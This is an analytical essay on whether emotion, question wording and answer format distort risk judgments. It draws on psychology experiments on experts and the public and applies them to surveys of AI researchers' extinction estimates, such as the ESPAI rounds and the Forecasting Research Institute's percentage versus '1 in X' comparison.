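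Fischhoff and colleagues also compared people who lived within 100 miles of the World Trade Center with people who lived farther away. Those nearby judged the terrorist events somewhat more likely, but not the routine ones, so terrorism ranked higher relative to flu and crime. Among adults, the difference appeared in men but not reliably in women. The change in ranking could come from feeling, since the attacks were a larger part of daily life near New York, or equally from reasoning, since terrorists might strike the same city again. The survey cannot separate these explanations because people cannot be randomly assigned to live near an attack.

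### Emotional prizes and insensitivity to numbers

Sunstein's argument that emotion makes people neglect probability draws on *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001). Like Loewenstein and colleagues, Rottenstreich and Hsee thought that feelings depend little on the exact odds. They therefore expected people to respond more to the odds when an outcome was unemotional, such as a sum of money, than when it was emotional.

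In one experiment, 40 people imagined choosing between a kiss from their favorite movie star and $50. The kiss was chosen by 35% of people when each prize was certain and by 70% when each had only a 1% chance. If the two groups were equal in size, that is a difference of seven people. This conflicts with standard theories of choice, in which cutting both chances from 100% to 1% should reduce the value of both prizes in the same proportion. Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed that people discounted the cash heavily when it became unlikely but still found a small chance of the kiss exciting.

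In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated this experiment and 27 other published ones with samples from 36 countries and territories. Among the 7,218 people who chose between the kiss and the cash, the effect disappeared. 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original. The effect was −0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.74 the first time. Across the project, only 15 of the 28 findings held up by the usual statistical standard, and the median effect fell from 0.60 to 0.15.

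Klein and colleagues did not repeat the electric shock experiment, which is closer to a question about danger. Sunstein reports that the typical participant in that experiment would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the typical participant would pay $1 and $18. FORRT's catalog entry on replications, *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, lists only the failed attempt with the kiss. That failure is a reason to want a large replication of the shock experiment before relying on its result, though it does not refute that result.

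All these experiments gave participants the odds instead of asking for an estimate, so they show how much weight people give a probability they already have. These results could help explain why an AI researcher's worry doesn't match their own estimate of, say, 5% or 90%, but not why the researcher gave that estimate.

The same psychologists also studied how people respond to amounts rather than chances. *Music, pandas, and muggers* (Hsee and Rottenstreich, 2004) distinguishes valuing something by feeling from valuing it by calculation. When people go by feeling, they notice whether a thing is present but are largely insensitive to how much of it there is, whereas they respond more consistently to the amount when they calculate. In the panda experiment, people offered to donate more to save four pandas than one when dots represented the animals, but about the same when photographs did.

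Feldman and Tam (2021) repeated another of the experiments and again found that a prize's dollar value made less difference to people when the prize was music books than when it was cash. The effect was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in answers in the original and 1% in the replication, according to FORRT's *Music, Pandas, and Muggers*. FORRT records the outcome as mixed.

Which kind of insensitivity is real matters for the AI surveys, because the two kinds have opposite effects on the ranking. The invented researchers give misinformation a 90% chance and 1 unit of harm, and extinction a 5% chance and 1,000 units. If they multiply probability by harm, extinction scores 50 and misinformation 0.9. If their feelings depend only on severity, extinction leads by even more, at 1,000 to 1. If their feelings depend only on probability, misinformation leads by 0.9 to 0.05.

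Insensitivity to amounts has the better replication record, and it would push extinction down a list of worries, which fits the UCL result. But extrapolating from music books to human extinction is a large step, and an effect that explains 1 or 2% of the variation could not make 1,000 units of harm count as one. The panda result is more dramatic, but an AI survey is more like its dots than its photographs, since a line of text about a risk contains no pictures.

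### Ratings, prices, words and percentages

Changing the answer format can reverse a ranking even when nobody tries to change how people feel. Slovic and Tversky studied pairs of bets in which one offered a good chance of a small prize and the other a small chance of a larger one. According to Slovic and colleagues, the researchers tried to make the answer formats equivalent by telling participants that they would play whichever bet in a pair they rated more attractive or priced higher, depending on the task. Anyone with a settled preference should have put the same bet first both times. Instead, the bet with the better chance of winning got the higher rating 80 to 90% of the time and the higher price only 10 to 15% of the time.

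The researchers first thought that the form of the answer caused the reversal. If so, a percentage scale should also draw attention to chance, and a scale of concern might draw more attention to how bad an outcome is. An AI researcher could then rank misinformation first by probability and extinction first by concern, while feeling the same when answering both questions. The results with gambles only make this plausible, because people judged how good a bet was in both formats, whereas worry and probability are different judgments.

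The five-cent loss that made a gamble more attractive on a rating scale also made people more likely to choose it. Slovic and colleagues gave 96 Oregon students a choice between $2 for certain and the $9 gamble. Without the small loss, 33% took the gamble, compared with 61% when the loss was included. The loss evidently changed how good the gamble seemed, not just how people used the rating scale.

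The closest laboratory parallel to switching between a worry scale and a percentage is Windschitl and Wells's *Measuring Psychological Uncertainty* (1996). It compared numerical measures of uncertainty with verbal ones, on which people choose among phrases such as "quite unlikely" and "fairly likely". The verbal answers were more sensitive to the context in which people judged an event.

Context can change how people describe their chances even when the odds stay the same. As a hypothetical example, suppose you hold 20 of the 100 tickets in a raffle. In one version, five other people hold 16 tickets each. In another, one person holds the other 80. Your chance of winning is 20% in both, and most people asked for a percentage would work that out. If asked for a phrase instead, they might well choose a more hopeful one for the first version, because they compare themselves with each rival and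 hold more tickets than any of them.

Windschitl and Wells think that asking for a number prompts people to reason by rules, while asking for words leaves more room for intuition. If so, passing impressions should affect answers to a probability question less than answers to a worry question. In the raffle, however, numerical answers are protected because anyone can calculate the probability with simple arithmetic. An AI researcher can't calculate the chance of extinction this way, and may start with an impression and pick a percentage to fit it. Context would then affect the percentage as much as a verbal answer, even though the percentage looks more exact.

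The parallel is also incomplete because both of their formats asked how likely something was, and neither asked about worry. The use of words rather than numbers is only one difference between a worry question and a probability question. If AI surveys changed only that, by asking for the likelihood of extinction in words, any remaining gap between those answers and the worry answers would have to come from something else.

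### Worry and likelihood in the same people

Surveys that ask the same people about both worry and risk avoid the problem of comparing different samples. In *Worry and Risk Perception*, the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg (1998) found that the two were only weakly correlated. In the European climate surveys, the correlation between worry and expected effects was similarly weak, at 0.30, which means that the two answers share 9% of their variation (0.30 squared).

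A weak correlation between worry and perceived probability can have several causes. People may answer carelessly, which weakens any correlation. They may also agree about how likely a danger is but differ in temperament or in how badly it would affect them. A farmer and an office worker, for example, can think a drought equally likely and have different reasons to worry about it, without either of them misjudging the risk.

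A correlation across people also doesn't show how each person ranks several risks. For example, everyone might worry more about plane crashes than car crashes but consider car crashes more likely. Worry and probability could still be perfectly correlated across people for each kind of crash, if those who gave it a higher probability also worried about it more. Conversely, worry and probability could be unrelated across people even though the average person ranks the risks the same way on both. Finding out whether worry reorders AI risks therefore requires comparing each researcher's ranking by worry with the same researcher's ranking by probability.

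Health psychologists have since built scales that measure felt and estimated risk separately. *The Tripartite Model of Risk Perception (TRIRISK)* (Ferrer, Klein and colleagues, 2016) divides the perception of a health risk into three parts. The deliberative part is a person's reasoned estimate of the chance of getting a disease. The affective part covers worry and fear about it. The experiential part is a gut sense of being vulnerable, which a person may have without being upset. A question that uses the word "feel" therefore does not necessarily measure an emotion. A doctor who says "I feel at risk" after a day among coughing patients may be reporting an impression of likelihood without any fear.

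Weinstein, Kwitel and colleagues (2007), in *Risk perceptions*, found that questions about feeling at risk predicted flu vaccination better than questions that asked people to judge how likely flu was. They interviewed 428 students and staff at three American universities in the fall, before the vaccine became available, and returned early the next year to find out who had gotten vaccinated.

The first interviews took place before the vaccine was available, so the answers could not simply reflect a shot that people had already had that season. They could still reflect habit, since people who got vaccinated every year may have long felt vulnerable to flu. Either way, predicting who will get vaccinated is different from predicting who will get the flu. A person can feel vulnerable, get the shot and still have a poor idea of how common the disease is.

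## Whether feeling influences experts in other fields

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, who rarely estimate risks as part of their work, so AI researchers might react differently. Risk researchers long held that experts judge dangers by the facts, while the public judges them by dread, a group of traits that includes how catastrophic and uncontrollable a danger seems. If training does make experts less influenced by dread, we can infer little about AI surveys from experiments on the public.

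### Fifteen experts and thirty hazards

This view comes in large part from a study that Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe in *Rating the Risks*. Three lay groups (members of the League of Women Voters, students, and members of a club for business and professional people) and 15 professional experts rated the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Each person gave the least risky item a 10 and rated the others against it, so a rating of 200 meant that an item was 20 times as risky. The researchers then compared the ratings with the best available estimates of annual deaths, which they had for 25 of the items.

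The experts' average ratings closely followed the death estimates, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups. League members and students rated nuclear power the riskiest item, while the experts rated it much lower and saw more risk than the public in surgery, swimming and X-rays. Slovic and colleagues could predict the League members' and students' ratings almost perfectly from how dreaded and how lethal each hazard seemed to them and their estimates of deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one. The experts' ratings were unrelated to dread or any of the other eight characteristics studied.

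The experts agreed with the public about which hazards had these characteristics. When the researchers asked directly about dread, control and so on, all four groups gave similar answers. But the experts apparently left these characteristics out when they rated risk.

Some of the public's alarm about nuclear power also came from beliefs about how many people it could kill. Almost 40% of respondents expected it to cause more than 10,000 deaths if the next year was disastrous, and more than 25% expected at least 100,000. The official Reactor Safety Study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, and the odds against it happening in the next year at about two million to one. Anyone who expected 100,000 deaths had good reason to rate nuclear power as very risky, whatever they felt about it. However, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report in *Facts vs. Fears* that a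 review committee was certain the official study had understated its margins of error.

*Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with the public, and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently or more accurately. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) points out that the belief in experts' greater accuracy rested on the 15 people in the original study, who are very unlikely to have been experts on all the hazards they judged, which included mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans. Most of the later studies found that experts saw less risk than the public, but none checked the answers against actual death rates. The experts and the public in these studies also differed in social and demographic characteristics that are related to how people judge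 risk.

For AI surveys, the most important of these criticisms concerns the word "risk". The researchers asked about the risk of dying across American society, but did not tell participants that they would compare the answers with death statistics. Wright and colleagues suggest that the experts thought they were being asked to estimate a quantity, while the public may have thought they were being asked to consider whether a risk was voluntary or controllable. If so, the two groups were answering different questions, and the experts' correlation of 0.92 may be due more to what "risk" means in their profession than to their judgments being unaffected by feeling.

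*An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) made a fairer comparison, between students and life insurance underwriters, whose job is to judge how likely applicants are to die. Both groups were fairly good at ranking causes of death by likelihood, but both overestimated the likelihoods. The students' direct estimates were no worse than the underwriters'. The underwriters did better only at judging how many times more likely one cause was to kill than another.

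### Nuclear specialists and radon

Lennart Sjöberg's research in Sweden suggests that experts may be calm only about risks in their own specialty. *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* (Sjöberg, 1996) describes a survey of the public and of experts working on nuclear waste. The experts were far more satisfied than the public with the plans for dealing with the waste. But they rated both non-nuclear risks and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, about as high as the public did.

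The experts' knowledge of radiation could explain why they were calm about nuclear waste but not about radon, even though both are radioactive. People breathe radon at home and it causes lung cancer, whereas well-stored waste exposes hardly anyone to radiation. The experts may have agreed with the public about radon because the public happened to be right.

Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, concludes more broadly from several decades of research that experts see risks much as the public does, except for the risks they are responsible for managing, which they judge to be drastically smaller. In the 1996 article, Sjöberg suggested that a sense of competence and familiarity might explain this. Self-selection could have the same effect, since people who are horrified by nuclear waste are unlikely to choose to work with it.

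Sjöberg also doubts that dread matters so much to the public. The near-perfect predictions in the original study were for each group's average ratings, and averaging hides most of the disagreement between individuals. For individuals' ratings, dread and newness together explain only about 20% of the variation. A weaker effect of dread on the public also narrows the supposed gap between the public and experts. Feeling still matters in Sjöberg's own model, where a specific fear of radiation is one of three main influences on how risky people consider nuclear waste, along with their attitude to nuclear power and their general tendency to see risks everywhere.

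### How toxicologists felt about chemicals

None of these comparisons measured how the experts felt about each hazard. Slovic and colleagues measured this in two studies of British toxicologists, who assess the harm that chemicals do. In the first study, the toxicologists' judgments of risk and benefit were inversely related, as the public's are. This relationship was linked to how good or bad they felt about each item, as the affect heuristic predicts.

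In the second study, the same toxicologists gave a "quick intuitive rating", from bad to good, to each of 30 chemical items, including benzene, aspirin, second-hand cigarette smoke and dioxin in food. They then judged the risk of a very small exposure to each one, defined as less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. At such a low dose, one might expect them to judge every risk as close to zero, regardless of how they felt about the chemical.

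Instead, 95 of the 97 toxicologists tended to see more risk in the chemicals they had rated as worse. The median correlation was −0.50, negative because high scores on the first scale meant "good". Feelings and risk judgments therefore shared about a quarter of their variation (0.50 squared) for the typical toxicologist. The researchers calculated a separate correlation for each toxicologist across the 30 chemicals, so the result concerns how one person orders several risks. The climate surveys could not show this kind of link, because their weak correlations between worry and expected harm compared different people.

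Slovic and colleagues take the result as evidence that experts, too, use their feelings to judge risk. But knowledge could produce both the quick rating and the later risk judgment. A toxicologist who quickly rates benzene as bad does so partly because it causes leukemia, and the same knowledge may raise the risk judgment. The researchers partly ruled this out by defining the dose relative to what would concern a regulator. A more poisonous chemical generally has a lower limit, so a hundredth of the limit should be safe for any chemical. However, some toxicologists think certain carcinogens have no safe dose, so they could reasonably judge a trace of benzene riskier than a trace of aspirin.

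The toxicologists who showed the strongest inverse relationship between risk and benefit in the first study also tended to show the strongest link between feeling and risk in the second. Knowledge of chemistry does not easily explain this overlap. A greater reliance on feeling would explain it, but so would a habit of rating everything from good to bad, whatever the scale is meant to measure.

*Evaluating Chemical Risks*, a survey of British toxicologists, found that they disagreed considerably about how toxic certain chemicals were, even after reading the same summaries of animal studies. They were unsure how well animal studies predict effects in humans, yet rather confident that scientists could assess human risks accurately. *Intuitive Toxicology II* found that the technical judgments of toxicologists in Canada were associated with their employer, gender and general outlook on society.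 This suggests that something besides the data influenced their answers, though none of these factors is a feeling.

### The same risk as a percentage and as a count

Experiments that randomly assign experts to different descriptions of the same risk avoid the main problem with the toxicologist studies, because the groups should on average have equal knowledge. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (2000), Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor studied forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who assess whether people with mental disorders are dangerous. The clinicians read summaries of real hospital cases and judged how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of discharge. In one survey, the researchers wrote to all 1,487 members of a professional association and received 409 replies (28%).

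In one comparison, the researchers gave clinicians an estimate of a patient's risk of violence instead of asking for one. Some read that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing a violent act after discharge, and others read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit one. Of those who read the percentage, 21% would have refused to discharge the patient, compared with 41% of those who read the count. Both descriptions give the same risk, and these clinicians make such judgments professionally.

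Slovic and colleagues attribute the difference to counts evoking more frightening images. In their view, "a 20% chance" makes a clinician picture one patient who will probably do nothing, while "20 out of every 100" makes the clinician picture 20 people committing assaults. But the experiment varied the description, not the fear itself, so other explanations are possible. A count may sound as if it came from the records of actual patients, which would make it more believable than a bare percentage. It may also lead clinicians to think about a policy of releasing all 100 patients, and 20 assaults may seem too many to accept.

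A follow-up, *Communicating Violence Risk*, tested the idea about images more directly with 226 clinical psychologists. If counts work by making violence easier to picture, a vivid description of the violence should have the same effect. Both made clinicians more cautious, but only those who worked in forensic facilities. Trust in hospital records can't easily explain the effect of vividness, so the result favors the idea about images, although a vivid description might also suggest a more serious assault.

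The effect appeared only in clinicians at forensic facilities, which is surprising because they presumably see more violent patients than their colleagues do and so might be harder to frighten. Perhaps a description brings back more memories of violence for them. The finding could also be a fluke, since effects that appear in only one subgroup often fail to replicate. If the finding holds up, working closely with a danger can make an expert more sensitive to how someone describes it.

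The clinicians' own estimates were also unstable. They gave lower probabilities when the response scale offered more choices among small numbers, and instruction in how to make such judgments did not remove this effect. *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, an earlier study, found a similar effect and concluded that people did not hold a consistent numerical probability in mind. The response scale can affect estimates without any emotion being involved. A clinician with only a vague sense that a patient is fairly safe may choose a position near the low end of the scale, whatever number is printed there.

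One result resembles the pattern people see in the AI surveys. Clinicians who answered with a count (such as "10 out of 100") gave lower likelihoods on average than those who answered with a probability, but they were more inclined to call a patient high risk at any given likelihood. The count format seems to have lowered their estimates while making each estimate more alarming, so an expert's probability and alarm can move in opposite directions when only the format changes.

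### Experts with and without feedback

Wright and colleagues argue that experts estimate probabilities well only when they know the subject, answer in a form they are used to, and work on a task that people can learn, usually from data and from finding out whether they were right. American weather forecasters meet all these conditions. They have large amounts of data and the output of statistical models, they give probabilities routinely, and they soon learn whether it rained. For some categories of weather, their forecasts were more accurate than those produced by the statistical techniques available at the time.

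Experience helps much less without useful feedback. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but in one study they were no better than other people at estimating how often certain hands occur, apparently because they had no reason to keep track. Underwriters may wait 20 years to find out that they insured the wrong person. During their training, senior colleagues mark them on how closely their judgments match the seniors' own, so a trainee can pass by learning the seniors' mistakes.

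Researchers who estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction are in a worse position than any of these professionals. They have no past cases to calculate a rate from, and no laboratory has tested the outcome on animals. They can learn from smaller AI failures, but they have to judge for themselves how much those failures reveal about extinction. If extinction happened, nobody would be left to learn from the forecast. Even the clinicians in the discharge experiment, who were given the probability, made different decisions depending on its format.

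This suggests that feeling can influence judgments of existential risk more than judgments of chemicals or patients. Slovic and colleagues cite a study of financial analysts that supports this idea. When analysts judged unfamiliar stocks, they seemed to rely on a general impression, expecting high returns and low risk from stocks they thought good and the reverse from stocks they thought bad. For familiar stocks, they associated higher risk with higher returns. General training in finance was not enough to keep analysts from relying on a general impression; they had to know the particular stock. Training in machine learning may likewise not stop a researcher from judging the risk of extinction by a general impression of AI.

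The main objection to this argument, which the toxicologists illustrate, is that fear and probability estimates can be correlated because both come from the same reasons. Technical reasons might persuade an AI researcher that advanced systems will be hard to control, and the researcher might then put the chance of extinction at 20% and become afraid. Finding that worried researchers give higher probabilities would therefore not show that worry had raised their estimates. To show that, someone would have to change the researchers' feelings without giving them new information, as the follow-up on violence tried to do with vivid descriptions.

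A lack of data also leaves room for influences that have nothing to do with emotion. In one experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked what share of failures each branch caused. People who saw the full diagram put 7.8% under "all other problems". When the researchers removed three branches, that share should have risen to 46.8% to cover the missing causes, but it only doubled. The shortened diagram misled professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience almost as easily. People are unlikely to have strong feelings about a faulty ignition, so the mechanics must have relied on the diagram. An AI expert who chooses concerns from a printed list could overlook a risk missing from the list in the same way.

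Even if feeling strongly influences AI researchers, it is unclear which way it would move their estimates. The research on nuclear specialists suggests that people who work on a technology see less risk in it than outsiders do, perhaps partly because they like their field. In AI researchers, that liking would work against any fear of extinction, and many probably feel some of both.

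## How much wording changes probability estimates about AI

Rewording a question can change AI researchers' estimates without appealing to feeling, for example by asking for a date instead of a percentage or by naming a cause of the disaster. If rewording alone can double an estimate, a twofold gap between two surveys is not evidence that feeling caused it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists framing effects (changes in answers caused by wording that should not matter) among the limitations of expert surveys. ESPAI is the most useful source on the size of these effects because AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to different versions of its questions.

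### ESPAI's sample and random versions

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had recently published at five AI conferences or in one journal, including everyone whose contact details it could find. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Of those contacted, 2,778 people (15%) took part between October 5 and 24, and people have argued about that response rate since. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the results in October 2025.

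If groups shown different versions answer differently by more than chance would allow, the questions must be the cause. Grace adds that the team tested the questions on people who thought aloud while answering, which should have caught the worst misunderstandings.

Most respondents had not studied the subject closely. Only 10.3% described the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest. Someone who has never estimated the chance of extinction has to make up a number when asked, and the question's wording can influence it. Still, respondents who had thought only a little or very little about these impacts gave a median extinction estimate of 5%, the same as the whole sample.

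Grace led another round in 2024 and wrote in 2025 that its results were coming soon. They had not appeared by late March 2026, when the creator of a Manifold bet on them, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), extended its deadline to wait for them. So the 2023 round appears to be the latest with published results.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

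ESPAI's questions about timing come in two versions. In the "fixed-probabilities" version, respondents estimate the number of years until a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having been reached. In the "fixed-years" version, they estimate the chance that it will be reached within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Both versions cover the same beliefs, since a person who thinks there is a 50% chance within 20 years can say so in either.

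Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average chance reached 50%. For high-level machine intelligence, that year was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities version and 34 years away in the fixed-years version. The fixed-years version also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

The two wordings also produce different probabilities for the same period. The group given fixed probabilities reached 50% after 17 years, so the chance of such machines within 20 years is above 50% on its curve, but below 50% on the other group's. Depending on which version they quote, someone could report that AI researchers think machines are likely or unlikely to outperform people at everything by the early 2040s.

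One possible explanation is that respondents take hints from the numbers on the form. Those who see a list of 10, 20 and 50 years may infer that 50 years is a reasonable time to wait, and cautious respondents may keep the first two percentages low to leave room for the third. Nothing on the other version of the form suggests a distant date. The response scale similarly influenced the clinicians who judged psychiatric patients.

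The effect of wording is also large compared with the effect of a year of news about AI. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. Answers to the two versions of the 2023 question differed by 17 years. Even the later of the two 2023 dates came before the combined forecast from 2022, though, so the news did change people's minds. AI Impacts asks both versions in every round, so it can follow changes over time even though neither version gives a trustworthy date.

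*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, also split its respondents, giving some fixed dates and others fixed probabilities. Its instructions explained the percentages in words, such as by saying that an event with a 50% chance is as likely to happen as not.

### Every task or every occupation

The difference is even larger for ESPAI's questions about jobs. Some respondents forecast when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others forecast the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. The gap was 75 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in the 2022 survey. It is much smaller at a 10% chance, which the forecasts reached in 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

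The order is surprising because a job is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. If anything, the date for occupations should be earlier, because some tasks may not belong to any occupation. Not everyone accepts this reasoning. A respondent might think that a machine could do each of a head nurse's tasks separately and still be unable to run the ward.

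The two sets of questions also differ in other ways, so the 69-year gap may not be due to one word alone. Only the version about tasks tells respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", which rules out wars and other setbacks that could delay progress. The version about occupations first asks for dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asks respondents to think of a job that would be among the last machines could take over, and to estimate when that would happen. After dating such a job, respondents will probably give a late date for all jobs.

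Feelings could also influence the answers here, since the respondents are AI researchers and one of the four occupations is their own. Some may dislike imagining their replacement. The survey has no version without that occupation, so its results cannot show whether this dislike affects the answers.

Grace and colleagues also estimated the date indirectly. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, then assumed progress would continue at the same speed. The median result was 19 years, close to the combined forecast of 24 years for tasks and far from the 93 years for occupations. This suggests that the occupation questions are the unusual ones, though it doesn't show that the task estimate is correct, because reaching human level in one area is easier than in all of them.

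### Four questions about disaster

The extinction questions produced much more similar answers. Every respondent was supposed to answer the long-run impact question in the first row of the table and one of the three extinction questions below it.

| Outcome in the question | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run impact, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
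| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The third row contradicts the second because its median is twice as high. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than all of them together. Naming a cause may help people think of a way the disaster could happen, as listing causes did in the experiment with the car diagram.

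The phrase "human inability to control" could raise the estimate by making the outcome more frightening, since lack of control is one of the traits that make up dread. It could equally raise the estimate by supplying a cause, and ESPAI does not include a version that names a less frightening cause, such as a laboratory accident. Fear may therefore have a small effect even when two probability questions are compared.

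The doubled median exaggerates the difference. In the second row, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, and the median was 5%. In the third row, 51% gave at least 10%, so the median was 10%. Because at most about 3% of respondents in the second row can have chosen a number between 5% and 10%, a difference of four percentage points was enough to double the median. With groups of this size, that difference could be chance, although the version about control also had the higher median in 2022.

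Adding a limit of 100 years had a more sensible effect. The limit cannot raise the true probability, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 47% to 41%. The small drop suggests that most respondents who see a substantial risk expect it to arise within a century.

The first question drew the lowest answers, which is harder to explain. It covers any extremely bad outcome, and respondents answer it assuming that high-level machine intelligence will exist. If most of the danger comes from such machines, its probabilities should be the highest of the four. The format may explain the discrepancy, because respondents had to divide 100 percentage points among five outcomes, while each of the other three questions covered only one.

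Some changes of wording made no difference. ESPAI asked how much society should prioritize research on AI safety and gave four examples of such research. In 2023, half the respondents also saw a fifth example, about bias in AI, and their answers were no different from those of the other half.

Rewording the extinction question changed the share of researchers giving at least 10% by up to 13 percentage points. If placing a worry question before one of these questions changed that share by five points, we couldn't conclude that worry had a larger effect than ordinary rewording. Grace calls the 5% median robust across the variants, and the table supports this. But all four questions asked for percentages, so they test changes in wording with almost no change in answer format. Answers to the timing questions, where the format did change, changed much more.

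### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute found the largest known effect of answer format on extinction estimates. In the summer and fall of 2022, the institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity's future. According to Bridget Williams, it included 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed college graduates, largely from the United Kingdom and the United States, on some of the same questions.

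When the 912 graduates gave percentages, their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin toss coming up tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The respondents then gave their own estimates in the form "1 in X".

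In the second survey, the graduates' median estimate for the probability of human extinction was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller than the 5% in the first. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times smaller than the earlier 2%. A 2% chance is higher than the chance of a coin landing heads six times in a row, while 1 in 30 million is a hundred times lower than the chance of being killed by lightning.

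The institute changed the answer format and added examples at the same time, so it is unclear which mattered. A percentage scale makes people think of whole numbers between 0 and 100, and the smallest of these above zero is 1 in 100. The "1 in X" format doesn't have this limit. But the examples also suggest what a small probability looks like, and the typical answer was close to the probability in the example about the newborn. Separating the two effects would take four groups, one for each combination of format (percentage or "1 in X") and examples (shown or not shown). If the examples were responsible, percentage estimates would also fall sharply once people had read that the chance of being killed by lightning is about 0.0003%.

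Neither version is neutral. The first may push answers up and the second down, so the lower figure is not automatically better. The most likely explanation is that most of the graduates thought extinction was possible but unlikely and had no number in mind, so their figures differed between the two versions.

Fear is an unlikely explanation, since the first survey doesn't seem designed to frighten people, or the second to calm them. The examples might make extinction less frightening by associating it with harmless curiosities, but no experiment on emotion and risk, including the one that followed September 11, has changed probability estimates by anything close to this factor.

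Arguments had far less effect than the form of the question did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the tournament's specialists and superforecasters debated for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and neither group changed the other's views much. Both groups had more settled opinions than the graduates, who were different people, and this may be why the debate had so little effect.

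### Would AI researchers react the same way?

The graduates were members of the public, and the institute did not give the "1 in X" version to the experts in its tournament. If AI researchers reacted the same way, we could learn very little from ESPAI's 5% about how likely they think extinction is. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to their respondents, but they expect technical knowledge and mathematical training to weaken it.

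Grace gives further reasons for doubt in the FAQ. Someone whose real estimate is 0.0001%, but who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally choose 0% or 1% rather than 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if all of them had meant tiny numbers. Some of the 0% and 1% answers might well stand for tiny probabilities, but the median would still be 5% even if all of them meant 1 in 30 million.

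This argument is strong against the possibility that people have a tiny number in mind and round it up, but weaker against the possibility that they have no number in mind. The graduates' median was 5% when they gave percentages, although by Grace's reasoning it should not have been that high if they believed the probability was something like 1 in 15 million.

Grace also calls the result extreme and surprising, and knows of no replication. Even if other teams replicated it, they would still have to find out whether the lower numbers are more reliable than the higher ones. These are fair reasons not to discard ESPAI's results, but the lack of replication is also a reason to run the experiment on AI researchers, which would be cheap.

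Grace's last point is that anyone who thinks about AI risk for long will come across other rare dangers and their odds, much as the graduates did in the follow-up. If this usually made people cut their estimates, the respondents who had thought most about AI risk should give the lowest ones. In ESPAI, their estimates were similar to other respondents' or somewhat higher. However, people who think extinction is likely have more reason to keep thinking about it, so this group may have started with higher estimates.

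The tournament offers some support for Grace. Its superforecasters gave extinction caused by AI a median of 0.38%, so experienced forecasters can give answers below 1% on a percentage scale. But their figure was still more than 100,000 times as high as the 1 in 30 million from the graduates' second survey. The AI experts in the tournament gave 3%, close to the ESPAI medians. None of these forecasters answered in the other format, so the tournament doesn't show how the examples would have affected their answers.

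### A share of votes reported as a probability

A dispute in 2025 concerned a survey question that many readers mistook for a probability question. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a group of experts called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). For the disputed question, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The institute then announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

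The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked its panelists "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. In a November 2025 forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a critic objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

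The two numbers can differ a great deal. Suppose an expert is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid because people disagree about what AI systems can do. The expert should then answer the institute's question with 20% for the rapid scenario, even though their own probability of rapid progress is zero. Such disagreement is realistic. A co-author of the report replied to the post that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true in 2025, whereas the critic considered that scenario close to human-level AI.

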